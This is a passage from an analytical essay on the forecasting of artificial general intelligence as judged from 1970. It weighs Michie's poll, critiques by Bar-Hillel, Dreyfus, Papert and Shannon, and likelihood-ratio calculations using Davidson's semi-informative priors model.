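About a quarter of the people in Michie's poll expected human-level machines within twenty years, but nearly all the predictions in print by 1970 that gave a date came from people who expected such machines within a few decades. The simplest explanation is that optimists had more reason to publish.

A difference in publishing rates could produce this effect. Suppose that 27 of 100 researchers expect AGI within twenty years, as in the poll, and that one in three of these optimists publishes a date. That makes 9 predictions. If only 3 of the other 73 researchers publish one, the forecaster finds 12 predictions, three-quarters of them optimistic. Even if she read everything in print, she could badly overestimate how many researchers were optimistic. The publishing rates are invented, but Muehlhauser's finding that most early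 papers said nothing about timelines suggests that researchers usually didn't publish predictions.

The problem is worse for us than it was for a forecaster in 1970, because later collectors and writers have selected which predictions we see. In the collection of 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser studied, only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, and he thinks the collectors may have favoured forecasts that were easy to find. Grace notes that Michie's poll covered more people than all the pre-2005 predictions in that collection. Writers who want a striking example ignore most of those five early forecasts and quote Simon's sentence without its context, or the *Life* quotation without the denial.

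The predictions weren't independent, either. Simon and Newell worked together, and Minsky cited Simon's agreement in support of his own view, so their shared optimism is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached it separately.

Some researchers who expected AGI soon may have kept quiet, because a scientist who promised thinking machines risked looking like a crank. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described the field as having always been on the border of respectability. But if the pressure to hide optimism had been the stronger effect, a poll should have found more optimists than the published record did, and Michie's found fewer.

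Experts of the period were overconfident about other technologies too. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century, and indicated that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. A panel of eight experts later judged that only about 45 per cent had come true, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The list included the widespread use of computers in business, which happened, and human hibernation for months or years, which did not. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known this result, but it suggests that the confidence of AI's founders partly reflected a wider overconfidence at the time, rather than unusually good evidence in their own field.

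### How the two signals score

The pass mark for confident predictions is three leading researchers. Simon, Minsky and Good make exactly three, so the signal counts as present. A stricter judge could exclude Simon because of the passage on comparative advantage, or Minsky because "a generation" is vague, and mark the signal as partial.

The fact that a few leading figures predicted AGI soon should hardly have changed the forecast either way. Michie's poll gives a rough idea of how often to expect such predictions when AGI is far off, as it was in 1972. Seventeen respondents expected human-level machines within twenty years. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of publishing a date, the chance that at least three would do so is about 96 per cent. Even if three such predictions were certain when AGI is near, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 to 96, or 1.04. With a one-in-five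 chance of publishing, this limit rises to about 1.45. Not all of the seventeen were leading figures, so the true limit could be somewhat higher, but a few confident predictions are almost inevitable in a field of this size.

The timing of the predictions supports the same conclusion. Simon gave his talk in 1957, before SAINT, STUDENT, SHRDLU and the other impressive programs of the 1960s, so they can't have been the reason for his confidence. Good kept revising his dates as the results came in, and he became more cautious.

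The record of earlier forecasts was worse. Three of Simon and Newell's four had failed by the deadline, and the fourth was arguable. In January 1954 Leon Dostert, who led the machine translation work at Georgetown University, said that computers might well be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three, but ALPAC found in 1966 that they still were not. Progress came closest to beating a forecast when Wang's program refuted Newell, Shaw and Simon's dismissal of automatic proof procedures, but that dismissal had no deadline. Most forecasts whose deadlines had passed came true late or not at all, so this signal counts as absent.

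Forecasts about hardware did much better. Moore's prediction for 1970 came true on time, so the forecaster had no reason to think that everyone in computing exaggerated. Predictions of what programs would be able to do were less reliable, and they mattered most for AGI.

She should still have been careful about how much to conclude from the failures. The field was only 14 years old in 1970, so any forecast made since Dartmouth that had already come due had looked ahead 14 years or less. People who expected slower progress had named later dates or none, so nobody could yet check whether they were right. The forecasts she could check were therefore the boldest ones, and a field can miss bold ten-year forecasts and still succeed within forty years. Their failure was good evidence against AGI in the 1970s, and against trusting Simon's date of 1980 in particular, but much weaker evidence about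 whether AGI would arrive by 2000.

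## Reasons for doubt already in print by 1970

Before any of the founders' deadlines passed, several people had explained why AI might take longer than the founders expected. Some critics worked in the field, and others knew little about computers. A forecaster in 1970 could have read their arguments and, in most cases, the replies.

### The box in the pen

Some of the earliest detailed doubts came from machine translation, which researchers had put more effort into than almost anything else in AI. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on the problem, reviewed the field in 1960. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes him at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

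Bar-Hillel said that researchers had solved many problems in the first year or so, which had convinced many of them that a working system was close. But he said they had solved "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. A team that solves 90 of 100 known problems in a year can't assume the last ten will take only another six weeks if it began with the easy ones, as most teams do.

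Bar-Hillel illustrated the hard problems with a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box, and finally he finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking, because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains that fact. A programmer could add the sizes of boxes and pens, but the next sentence would depend on some other fact. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer an encyclopaedia of everything people know.

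By 1970, SHRDLU could reject a reading that made no sense in its scene, which is roughly what Bar-Hillel had said a program couldn't do. It could do this because Winograd had given it a complete list of what was on the table, but Bar-Hillel had argued that nobody could write such a list for the world. He did allow that a machine might succeed if it could learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word".

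ALPAC, the government's committee on machine translation, had readers rate human and machine translations for clarity and for how much of the original meaning they kept. The machine translations did worse on both. The committee recommended funding basic research in computational linguistics and ways to make human translation faster and cheaper.

Part of ALPAC's case was economic. It found no shortage of human translators, which was a good reason to spend less on machine translation but did not show how hard the problem was. Its finding about the quality of machine translation was more relevant to a forecaster, though it covered only the systems of the day and their immediate prospects.

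### How quickly a search grows

Most symbolic programs worked by trying sequences of steps. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 100 possible paths after two steps, a million after six and a trillion after twelve. A computer that checks a million paths a second would take one second to check every six-step path and eleven and a half days to check every twelve-step path.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968) took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess.

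| Moves ahead | Checkers (7 choices) | Ten choices | Chess (30 choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 100 | 900 |
| 6 | 118,000 | 1 million | 729 million |
| 12 | 13.8 billion | 1 trillion | 531,000 trillion |

Faster computers let a program search only a little further ahead. If their speed doubles every year, they become about 1,000 times faster in ten years. With ten choices at each step, that lets a program look three steps further ahead, or about two in chess, where each step has more choices.

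AI's founders had turned to heuristics because there were too many possibilities to search exhaustively. Newell wrote in 1955 that a chess program would take much too long to find an interesting move if it had to examine the pieces one after another. A few years later he, Shaw and Simon described chess as a search among exponentially growing possibilities. Dreyfus replied that every heuristic tried so far either threw away some good moves or left too many to search. His objection is weaker than it sounds, because people miss good moves too.

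Some critics got the arithmetic wrong. Dreyfus explained the success of checkers programs by saying they could explore every possibility to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". With seven choices a move and a million sequences a second, a search that deep would take about 2,500 years. Papert pointed out that the phrase might have meant only "twenty or fewer", but that reading would not distinguish checkers from chess.

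The growth of search was a problem for particular methods, and a programmer who understood a subject well could sometimes avoid it, as Wang had in logic and Moses in calculus. Knowing about it would have helped a forecaster mainly in judging demonstrations. With ten choices at each step, a twelve-step problem takes a million times as much work as a six-step one, so a program that solves six-step problems in a second is much further from solving twelve-step problems than it looks. She should therefore have expected general programs such as GPS, which had succeeded on small puzzles, to have great trouble with larger problems unless somebody found a much better way to guide them.

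### Shannon, Pierce and Taube

At the 1961 panel discussion where Minsky offered his bet about handwriting, John Pierce of Bell Labs lectured on what computers did well and badly. He began by admitting that he was no expert on them. According to the transcript that Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static, based on existing computers and on practices already going out of date. Pierce said he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point.

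Minsky suggested that even the IBM 704, with more memory, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it. Pierce complained that people liked to talk about future events that nobody could prove wouldn't happen.

McCarthy was right that the weakness of existing programs didn't limit what later ones could do. But he could have said the same whether AGI was ten years away or two hundred, so his argument gave a forecaster no reason to shorten her timelines. Pierce said he didn't know what would happen, so he wasn't forecasting slow progress either.

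Pierce went on to chair ALPAC, whose members included Anthony Oettinger of Harvard. Oettinger had built an early mechanical dictionary, and Dreyfus quoted his pessimism about translation. A forecaster who treated Pierce, Oettinger and ALPAC as three independent judgements would have counted some of the same opinions twice.

Claude Shannon, speaking at the same event, accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, but only if somebody could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He added that the imitation would probably be very slow. He thought that pattern recognition and translation might need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a job that was easy to describe. He expected small enough components within a decade, but thought designing the machine might be much harder because it would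 take "very penetrating insights".

This is a fair description of how a neural network works, although today's networks run on digital computers. In 1963 Shannon predicted remarkable advances from heuristic programs over the next ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neurons in that time without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. His doubts deserved particular attention because he had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop and thought well of the symbolic approach.

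Mortimer Taube, the librarian who relied on Gödel's theorem, published his book in 1961 too. He also argued that translation needs intuition, because words don't correspond neatly between languages, and that computers can't have intuition. His claim about translation resembles Bar-Hillel's, but Bar-Hillel showed exactly which fact the computer lacked and why supplying it wouldn't solve the general problem, while Taube mostly fell back on Gödel again. He then seemed to argue that machines can't learn, but admitted that some programs had learned games such as checkers.

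Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's book after four chapters, so he may have missed something better. Nothing he found in those chapters should have changed anyone's forecast. The greater danger was that someone who read Taube first would decide that AI's critics didn't understand computers and skip the rest of them.

### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its work on AI. He gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND published the paper in December 1965 with a note that the views were his own.

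Dreyfus surveyed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found quick success followed by unexpected trouble in the first three, and no easy successes in pattern recognition. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full board instead of a smaller one.

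He also collected forecasts. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved geometry theorems, said hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. In August 1957 another researcher promised a machine that could read a whole printed page in about two years. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates for a reliable and versatile reader were now five years. By 1963 Oettinger expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typing, in the foreseeable future.

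Dreyfus thought researchers had misunderstood what counts as progress. In the introduction to a 1963 collection of AI papers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined it as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus said that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the Moon, even though he could never get there by climbing.

It's a good warning, but a forecaster can't use it to identify a dead end, because progress often slows for a while on routes that eventually succeed. Dreyfus therefore needed a separate reason to think that symbolic programs were on the wrong route, and he named three things that people do and programs, in his view, could not.

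He called one "fringe consciousness". Newell and Simon had recorded the thoughts of a chess player who first noticed that a rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions when analysing a move. Dreyfus argued that this was too few for the player to have found the rook by checking everything, so the rest of the board must have drawn his attention to it without his considering each piece.

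Dreyfus also thought programs lacked the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what isn't. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems. Before running it, they sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight that made large changes and four that made small ones, and told the program to plan with the eight. Dreyfus thought the sorting was the step that required insight, and the programmers had done it themselves.

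Dreyfus called the last one "ambiguity tolerance". "Stand near me" can mean within a few inches when said to a child in a crowd, and within a mile when said to a fellow physicist at a bomb test. People make a phrase only as precise as the situation requires, but he believed a digital computer had to remove every ambiguity before it could start.

The point about sorting was the most useful to a forecaster because she could check it against the programs. In GPS, ANALOGY and SHRDLU, a person had decided what was relevant before the program ran. The other two points depended more on how thinking feels, which is poor evidence about what a machine must do to get the same result.

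Dreyfus concluded that computers would do well at simple formal tasks such as routine logic, make limited progress at chess and harder mathematics, and make no progress at everyday language or open-ended problems. He thought the limit was already near. He recommended that people and computers share the work. In chess, for example, a person would choose a promising line and a machine would calculate the details.

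Muehlhauser read the paper half a century later and found its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

### Papert's reply and the game of chess

Papert wrote a memo dozens of pages long arguing that the paper was incompetent. The memo was a draft marked "not for distribution", but the analyst at ARPA could probably have got a copy from MIT.

Papert's most effective criticism was of Dreyfus's claim that AI had stagnated. Nearly all the programs Dreyfus discussed came from the 1963 collection, which reprinted some of the field's earliest work. Anyone who read only those papers would see early success and no later progress. Dreyfus discussed neither STUDENT nor ANALOGY, though students at MIT, where he taught, had recently written both. Papert added that by 1968 customers could choose from several dozen kinds of print reader, and that the main difficulty had been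 making them cheaper than human typists. A forecaster who had followed the programs of the 1960s would have known that AI had not stagnated, whatever she thought of their importance.

Papert also showed that some of the claims of impossibility were simply mistakes. Dreyfus had argued that each word in a sentence gets its meaning partly from the others, so a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with two equations:

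- x + y = 101
- x − y = 99

Neither unknown can be determined without the other, yet adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus also thought a digital computer could never see a line drawing of a cube as facing first one way and then the other. According to Papert, a program Adolfo Guzman wrote at MIT needed only a trivial change to do it. Dreyfus had repeatedly assumed that no procedure existed if he couldn't imagine one.

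In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". While a later paper by Dreyfus was in press, Papert arranged for him to play the program MacHack, which by Papert's account beat him easily. A computing newsletter printed the game with the quotation beside it. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about that sentence. But he had also said that chess programs had barely improved and were near their limit, and MacHack proved him wrong on both claims within about two years. Papert argued that if Dreyfus said MacHack didn't count because it was no champion, he had no quarrel with researchers who only hoped for ordinary human ability, and that if it did count, his way of finding the limit was unreliable.

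The game was weak evidence of MacHack's strength because it was a single game against a philosopher, and the tournament ratings were a much better guide. It was also not evidence against Dreyfus's more important claims. Chess has fixed rules and everything relevant is on the board, so a player doesn't have to decide which facts about the world matter to the next move. Bar-Hillel's example of the box and the pen, which depends on knowledge of the world, remained as hard for programs as before.

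Papert's memo contained an argument for longer timelines, although he didn't present it as one. He listed four barriers that might hold up an intelligent robot: things no finite machine can do, gaps in theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. He said Dreyfus saw only the first. Papert believed that intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and the main obstacles were money and people. He mentioned ideas that might take a hundred person-years of programming, or a billion bits of memory, about a hundred times what a PDP-10 program could use.

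Those figures alone don't imply a wait of decades, since twenty programmers could do a hundred person-years of work in five years and memory was growing quickly. But Papert was discussing a "mildly intelligent" robot. If even that was beyond one programmer with one computer, the doctoral projects of the 1960s were a poor guide to how long AGI would take.

### Doubts about when and doubts about whether

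Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by 2000 and a 40 per cent chance by 2050. She then reads an argument that AGI is impossible and thinks there is a one in four chance that it is right. Both figures fall by a quarter, to 7.5 and 30 per cent, but her view of when AGI would arrive if it is possible stays the same. An argument for delay might halve the first figure and barely change the second, which is far more useful to someone choosing between dates.

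Taube's argument was entirely about impossibility. Bar-Hillel also argued for impossibility when he said no imaginable program could understand the sentence about the pen, but his remark that researchers had solved the easy problems first was a reason to expect delay. The growth of search was another reason to expect delay, since a better method might get round it but nobody could say when one would arrive.

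Dreyfus is harder to classify. He said repeatedly that digital computers could not do what people do, yet he accepted that the brain was a physical device and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it. He objected that nobody knew the equations needed for the simulation and that solving them would take far too long. Knowledge and computing speed can both improve, so this was a claim about delay. He also allowed that a different kind of machine might succeed in the long run. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, Dreyfus was predicting that symbolic AI would stall and that AGI would require another approach, but he gave no date.

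Shannon came closest to giving a date. He expected ten or twenty good years for heuristic programs but thought machines smarter than people were still a long way off. A forecaster who trusted him would have shifted probability from the 1970s and early 1980s to later decades, but she would have had almost no basis for choosing between 2000 and 2050.

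## How far a forecaster in 1970 should have shortened timelines

A forecaster at the end of 1970 had to weigh Shannon's doubts, which suggested later dates for AGI, against the programs of the 1960s, which suggested earlier ones. The table lists the scores of all eight signals, with a rough likelihood ratio for each one taken alone. A ratio above 1 favours AGI being near.

| Signal | Score at the end of 1970 | Rough likelihood ratio |
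|---|---|---|
| Quick succession of new capabilities | Present | About 2 |
| Growth in money and computing power | Present | Close to 1 |
| Confident expert predictions | Present | Slightly above 1 |
| Measured trend | Partial | Close to 1 |
| One method serving many tasks | Partial | Slightly above 1 |
| Tests not chosen by the builders | Partial | Close to 1 |
| Earlier forecasts beaten and not missed | Absent | About 0.7 |
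| Paid use outside the laboratory | Absent | Slightly below 1 |

Symbolic AI showed all three common signals but did not fully show any of the five harder ones. The ratios are judgements, and the 2 in the top row is the least certain because nobody knows how many impressive programs a field will produce when AGI is still far off.

Likelihood ratios only tell the forecaster how far to move. She also needs a probability to start from.

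### The chance of AGI before counting any signals

We can start with Davidson's model, which treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster gives the first year of serious effort a 1/N chance of success, called the first-trial probability. In Davidson's preferred version, she begins as if she had already seen N trials, one of them successful, and each failed year adds another trial. After n failed years, she therefore gives the next year a 1/(N + n) chance of success.

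Suppose N is 300. The years from 1957 to 1970 were 14 failures, so her chance for 1971 is 1/314 and the chance of another failure is 313/314. If 1971 fails too, the chance of failure in 1972 is 314/315, and so on up to 1990. To find the chance that all twenty years fail, she multiplies:

313/314 × 314/315 × … × 332/333

The terms cancel to leave 313/333, so the chance of no AGI by the end of 1990 is 94.0 per cent and the chance of AGI is 6.0 per cent. In general, the chance of AGI in the next m years is m / (N + n + m − 1).

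| N | AGI by the end of 1990 | AGI by the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 300 | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 21.0% |
| 50 | 24.1% | 32.3% |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 57.1% | 66.7% |

The bottom row uses a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for someone who knows nothing except how often an event has happened so far. Davidson rejects it for AGI. In 1956 it would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent in the first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each trial lasts. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 per cent. Fourteen years of failure by 1970 don't correct the estimate enough, because it started far too high.

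He favours an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate, and thinks anything below 50 would be hard to justify. He bases this on comparisons between AGI and other undertakings, though he calls all these arguments fairly weak. He lists 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields set out to achieve, and these took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously allows a 25 per cent chance of success in a century, which makes N about 300. A comparison with technologies that transformed work suggests that N should be above 130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, give a similar figure.

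They also rely on history that a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known. One of his checks concerns the technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, and his evidence that experts consider AGI feasible comes from recent surveys. In 1970 the most vivid comparisons were quick successes. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years to build an atomic bomb, and Apollo had put men on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. But both projects began with much better theories of their task than AI had. The forecaster could have defended N = 100 as easily as N = 300, and that change alone would raise her forecast for 1990 from 6 to 15 per cent.

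Anyone repeating the calculation should take N from Davidson's own work. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 per cent, but that figure is his resulting estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. Using it as the first-trial probability would make N only 25 and raise the forecast for 1990 to 34 per cent.

### Allowing for a fast regime

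So far the forecaster has assumed that AI is an ordinary hard problem, but the Dartmouth group might have found the right method at the start. She can represent this possibility as a fast regime with N = 20, which gives an even chance of AGI by 1975. That is more optimistic than anything Davidson defends, but close to what Simon seemed to expect.

Suppose that in 1956 she gave the fast regime a weight of 20 per cent and the ordinary one, with N = 300, the other 80 per cent. These weights are purely illustrative. Out of 10,000 such cases, 2,000 are fast and 8,000 are ordinary. The calculation then goes as follows:

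1. The chance of 14 failures in a row is 19/33, or 57.6 per cent, in a fast case and 299/313, or 95.5 per cent, in an ordinary one.
2. At the end of 1970, 1,152 fast cases and 7,642 ordinary ones still have no AGI. The fast regime's weight has fallen from 20 to 13 per cent.
3. By the end of 1990, AGI arrives in 20/53, or 37.7 per cent, of the remaining fast cases, which is 435 of them. It arrives in 6.0 per cent of the ordinary ones, or 459.
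4. That makes 894 out of 8,794, or 10.2 per cent.

In 1956 the same forecaster would have given AGI a 15.3 per cent chance within twenty years. The 14 failures since then had cut her twenty-year forecast by a third, and any argument for shorter timelines first had to offset that drop.

### What the signals add

If the signals as a whole are three times as likely in a fast regime as in an ordinary one, each remaining fast case counts three times as much. The weighted count is then 3,456 for the fast regime and 7,642 for the ordinary one, which raises the fast regime's weight to 31.1 per cent. Her forecast for 1990 is 37.7 per cent under the fast regime and 6.0 per cent under the ordinary one. Weighting these by 31.1 and 68.9 per cent gives 15.9 per cent overall. The last column below shows when the probability of AGI would reach 50 per cent.

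| Combined likelihood ratio | Weight on the fast regime | AGI by the end of 1990 | AGI by the end of 2000 | Even chance by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no net evidence) | 13% | 10.2% | 13.8% | 2220 |
| 2 | 23% | 13.4% | 17.7% | 2170 |
| 3 | 31% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 2140 |
| 10 | 60% | 25.1% | 32.1% | 2050 |

A ratio of 3 would return the forecaster to roughly her 1956 forecast. Even with a ratio of 10, she would give AGI only a one in four chance of arriving by 1990.

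The easiest way to reach a large ratio is to multiply the ratios for signals that share a cause. For example, a forecaster might give more weight to money and confident experts than the table of scores suggests. She might also think that a burst of new programs occurs in 80 of every 100 fast cases and 40 of every 100 ordinary ones. In this example, funding grows in 90 per cent of cases with a burst and 20 per cent of those without, whether the case is fast or ordinary, and experts become confident at the same rates.

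On these figures, funding grows in 76 fast cases and 48 ordinary ones, a ratio of 1.58, and the ratio for confident experts is the same. All three signals appear together in about 65 fast cases and 32 ordinary ones, a ratio of 2, which is the same as for the programs alone. Once the forecaster knows about the programs, she therefore learns nothing more about the regime from the money and the confidence. If she mistakenly multiplied 2 by 1.58 and again by 1.58, she would get a ratio of 5, which would raise her forecast for 1990 from 13.4 to 19.7 per cent.

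The missed forecasts are evidence against a short timeline. Suppose that most of Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions would fail in 95 per cent of ordinary cases and in 65 per cent of fast cases that had not yet produced AGI. The ratio is then about 0.7. Multiplying it by the ratio of 2 for the programs gives 1.4 and a forecast of 11.5 per cent. This multiplication is easier to defend because the predictions were made before most of the programs existed, but the two pieces of evidence still overlap, since a field that had produced a world chess champion by 1967 would also have had a more impressive list of programs.

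If the pattern appears in perhaps 80 per cent of fast regimes, a ratio of 10 would mean that it appears in only 8 per cent of ordinary ones. By 1970 machine translation had already had its own burst of results, funding and bold predictions and then stalled, so it would have been hard to call the pattern rare. A combined ratio between 1 and 3 seems reasonable.

The starting assumptions matter about as much as the signals. If the forecaster gave the fast regime a probability of only 5 per cent in 1956, her forecasts for ratios of 1, 3 and 10 would be 7.0, 8.8 and 13.6 per cent. If she kept the probability at 20 per cent but made the fast regime less extreme, with N = 50, they would be 9.1, 12.9 and 18.1 per cent.

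### Counting researchers or computing power

A year in which a hundred people work on AI should count for more than a year in which ten do. Davidson therefore also tries counting each 1 per cent increase in cumulative researcher-years as one trial. He uses percentages because each doubling of effort seems to bring a similar amount of progress. His baseline is growth of 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. If a field grows twice as fast, each year counts as about two ordinary ones.

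He also tries counting increases in the computing power behind the largest AI project. He estimates that about five doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research. Research growing at 4.3 per cent a year takes about 16 years to double, so each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three years of that growth. The five-to-one ratio, which may be quite wrong for symbolic AI, comes partly from recent work on image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 44 in seven years.

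The next table applies these methods to 1970, with N = 300 and no fast regime.

| What she counts | Ordinary years, 1957–70 | Ordinary years, 1971–90 | AGI by the end of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 14 | 20 | 6.0% |
| Researchers, growing 8.6% a year | 28 | 40 | 10.9% |
| Researchers, growing 17.2% a year | 56 | 80 | 18.4% |
| Researchers, growing 17.2% a year until 1970, then level | 56 | 35 | 9.0% |
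| Computing power, doubling every two years | 22 | 32 | 9.1% |
| Computing power, doubling every year | 45 | 64 | 15.7% |

Nobody has a good count of AI researchers in this period. If there were 10 in 1956, which is only Davidson's supposition, growth of 17.2 per cent a year would have brought the number to about 90 by 1970. The fourth row describes a field that stops growing in 1970. It still makes 35 ordinary years of progress in the next twenty, because so little research had been done by 1970 that a steady workforce would more than quadruple the total. A forecaster who expected the Mansfield Amendment to hold budgets down had no reason to go as high as 18 per cent, but she could reasonably have gone above 6 per cent.

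Counting computing power can also reduce the forecast probability of AGI to almost zero. Davidson considers the possibility that developing AGI requires enough computing power to run something like a human brain for two weeks, just to find the bugs. He puts this at about 10²¹ operations, which would have taken a PDP-10 roughly 80 million years. If so, serious attempts couldn't begin until long after 1970, the 14 failed years were not evidence of anything, and the chance of AGI by 1990 was practically nil. His figure is recent, but von Neumann's estimate of the brain's activity would have led a forecaster in 1970 towards the same worry.

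### Objections to the model

The model leaves out everything people know about the state of AI, so its forecasts for the next few years are too high. Davidson admits this and suggests treating the years in which AGI is plainly out of reach as if they had already passed without it. When he does this for the years up to 2025, his estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent.

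The correction is just as large for 1970. The computers of the day were so far short of a brain that the forecaster could nearly rule out AGI in the 1970s. If she counts the years up to 1980 as failures, her forecasts change as follows:

| Combined likelihood ratio | AGI by the end of 1990 | AGI by the end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 19.9% |

Another objection is that Davidson's basic model makes success most likely in the first year. AGI probably requires several achievements, such as vision, language and planning, and a field is unlikely to complete them all in its first years. To test how much this matters, Davidson splits AGI into independent parts and sets the difficulty of each so that the chance of finishing them all within a century stays at about 25 per cent. This slightly raises his estimate for 2036, because it moves probability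 from the early decades to later ones.

In 1970 the field was still in those early decades, so the effect is reversed. With two parts, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 1990 falls from 6.0 to 5.1 per cent. With ten parts, each at 1/17, it falls to 2.1 per cent. Davidson argues that his results would hold under a different model. He may be right for a field more than sixty years old, but his argument is much weaker for one that is only fourteen.

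A single probability also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Her 10.2 per cent is a weighted average of 38 per cent under one hypothesis and 6 per cent under the other. One more striking program might change her estimate a good deal, but it would hardly change the estimate of someone who was sure the chance was 10.2 per cent. Her uncertainty could also affect what she recommends, since a funder who would badly regret being unprepared might plan for the 38 per cent even though it is probably wrong.

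Nobody has shown that the method makes good forecasts, either. Davidson suggests testing it on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, but leaves this for future work. Until someone does this, the model is best used to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent. A forecaster who gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 1990 should have been able to say which N she was assuming and why fourteen failures had not changed it.

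### Should she have deferred to the experts?

These calculations give the leading researchers' predictions almost no weight, which may seem arrogant, since Simon and Minsky had spent more than a decade on the problem and had built some of the few programs that worked. If the forecaster had read the RAND panel's answers as an even chance of AGI by 1990 and given them a quarter of the weight in her forecast, it would have risen from 10.2 to about 20 per cent.

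A forecaster in 1970 would have had difficulty deciding which experts to follow. Muehlhauser thinks Shannon's reputation in the early 1960s was probably higher than Simon's or Minsky's, and Shannon believed machines smarter than people were a long way off. Anyone who deferred to the most eminent expert might well have ended up with longer timelines. Most of the optimists' predictions that named a date had also failed by 1970.

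There is a better case for deferring to the field as a whole. A forecaster who weighted all the answers to Michie's 1972 poll equally, and took their dates at face value, would have put the chance of AGI by 1992 at 27 per cent. That is higher than even a likelihood ratio of 10 would justify. The poll came too late for a forecaster in 1970, but an analyst at ARPA could have asked researchers the same question. The respondents knew a great deal about writing programs, but they couldn't infer from this how many more discoveries AGI would need. The poll is a reason to doubt the lowest figures in the tables, but it isn't enough to justify 27 per cent.

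### Would more study have made her a sceptic?

Muehlhauser guessed that 15 hours of study might have left him an optimist, but that more than 40 would probably have made him a sceptic. He expected that his views would have ended up close to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially if he had studied the field after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus's paper.

He gives several reasons to doubt his guess. He might have found Dreyfus persuasive but assumed the paper contained some technical mistake, since the experts were unimpressed. He might have lost patience with Dreyfus's careless claims about what digital computers could never do. Or he might not have opened the paper at all, because a philosopher trained in the work of Martin Heidegger didn't sound like a promising critic of computer science. Even in 2016, when he knew how things had turned out, he expected the paper to be poor until he read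 it.

The number of hours spent can't matter most, because the founders had put in thousands and were still optimistic. But they had also staked their careers on the answer, so machine translation offers a fairer comparison. ALPAC studied the actual translations and was far gloomier than the RAND panel, which had only answered questionnaires. This is only one case, but it supports Muehlhauser's guess.

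A forecaster who studied the programs briefly would have learned what they did. With more study, she would also have learned that Wang's routine procedure had beaten the Logic Theorist and that someone had to prepare each new kind of problem for GPS. This should have lowered the likelihood ratio she gave to the burst of new capabilities, perhaps from 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2.

A forecaster in 1970 could have sided with Shannon and still given AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2000, since he attached no probability to "a long way".

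### The case for a modest shortening

Still, perhaps the forecaster should not have shortened her timelines at all. If the ratio was only 1.3 for the new programs and 0.7 for the missed predictions, the combined ratio was about 0.9, and she should have lengthened her timelines slightly. I. J. Good, who followed the field closely, moved his predicted dates later.

How far a forecaster in 1970 should have shortened timelines depends partly on the date being forecast. The missed predictions were evidence mainly against AGI arriving by the earliest dates, while the new programs were also evidence about later ones. The forecaster therefore had a better case for raising the probability of AGI by 2000 than by 1990.

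With the 1970s ruled out, a combined ratio of 2 would have raised the forecaster's estimate for 2000 from 8.6 to about 11 per cent. She could have defended 13 per cent, or even the high teens if she expected the number of researchers to keep growing quickly. To reach 50 per cent, she would have had to start nearly as optimistic as Simon or count the same evidence several times.

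## What happened after 1970 and how the forecasts score

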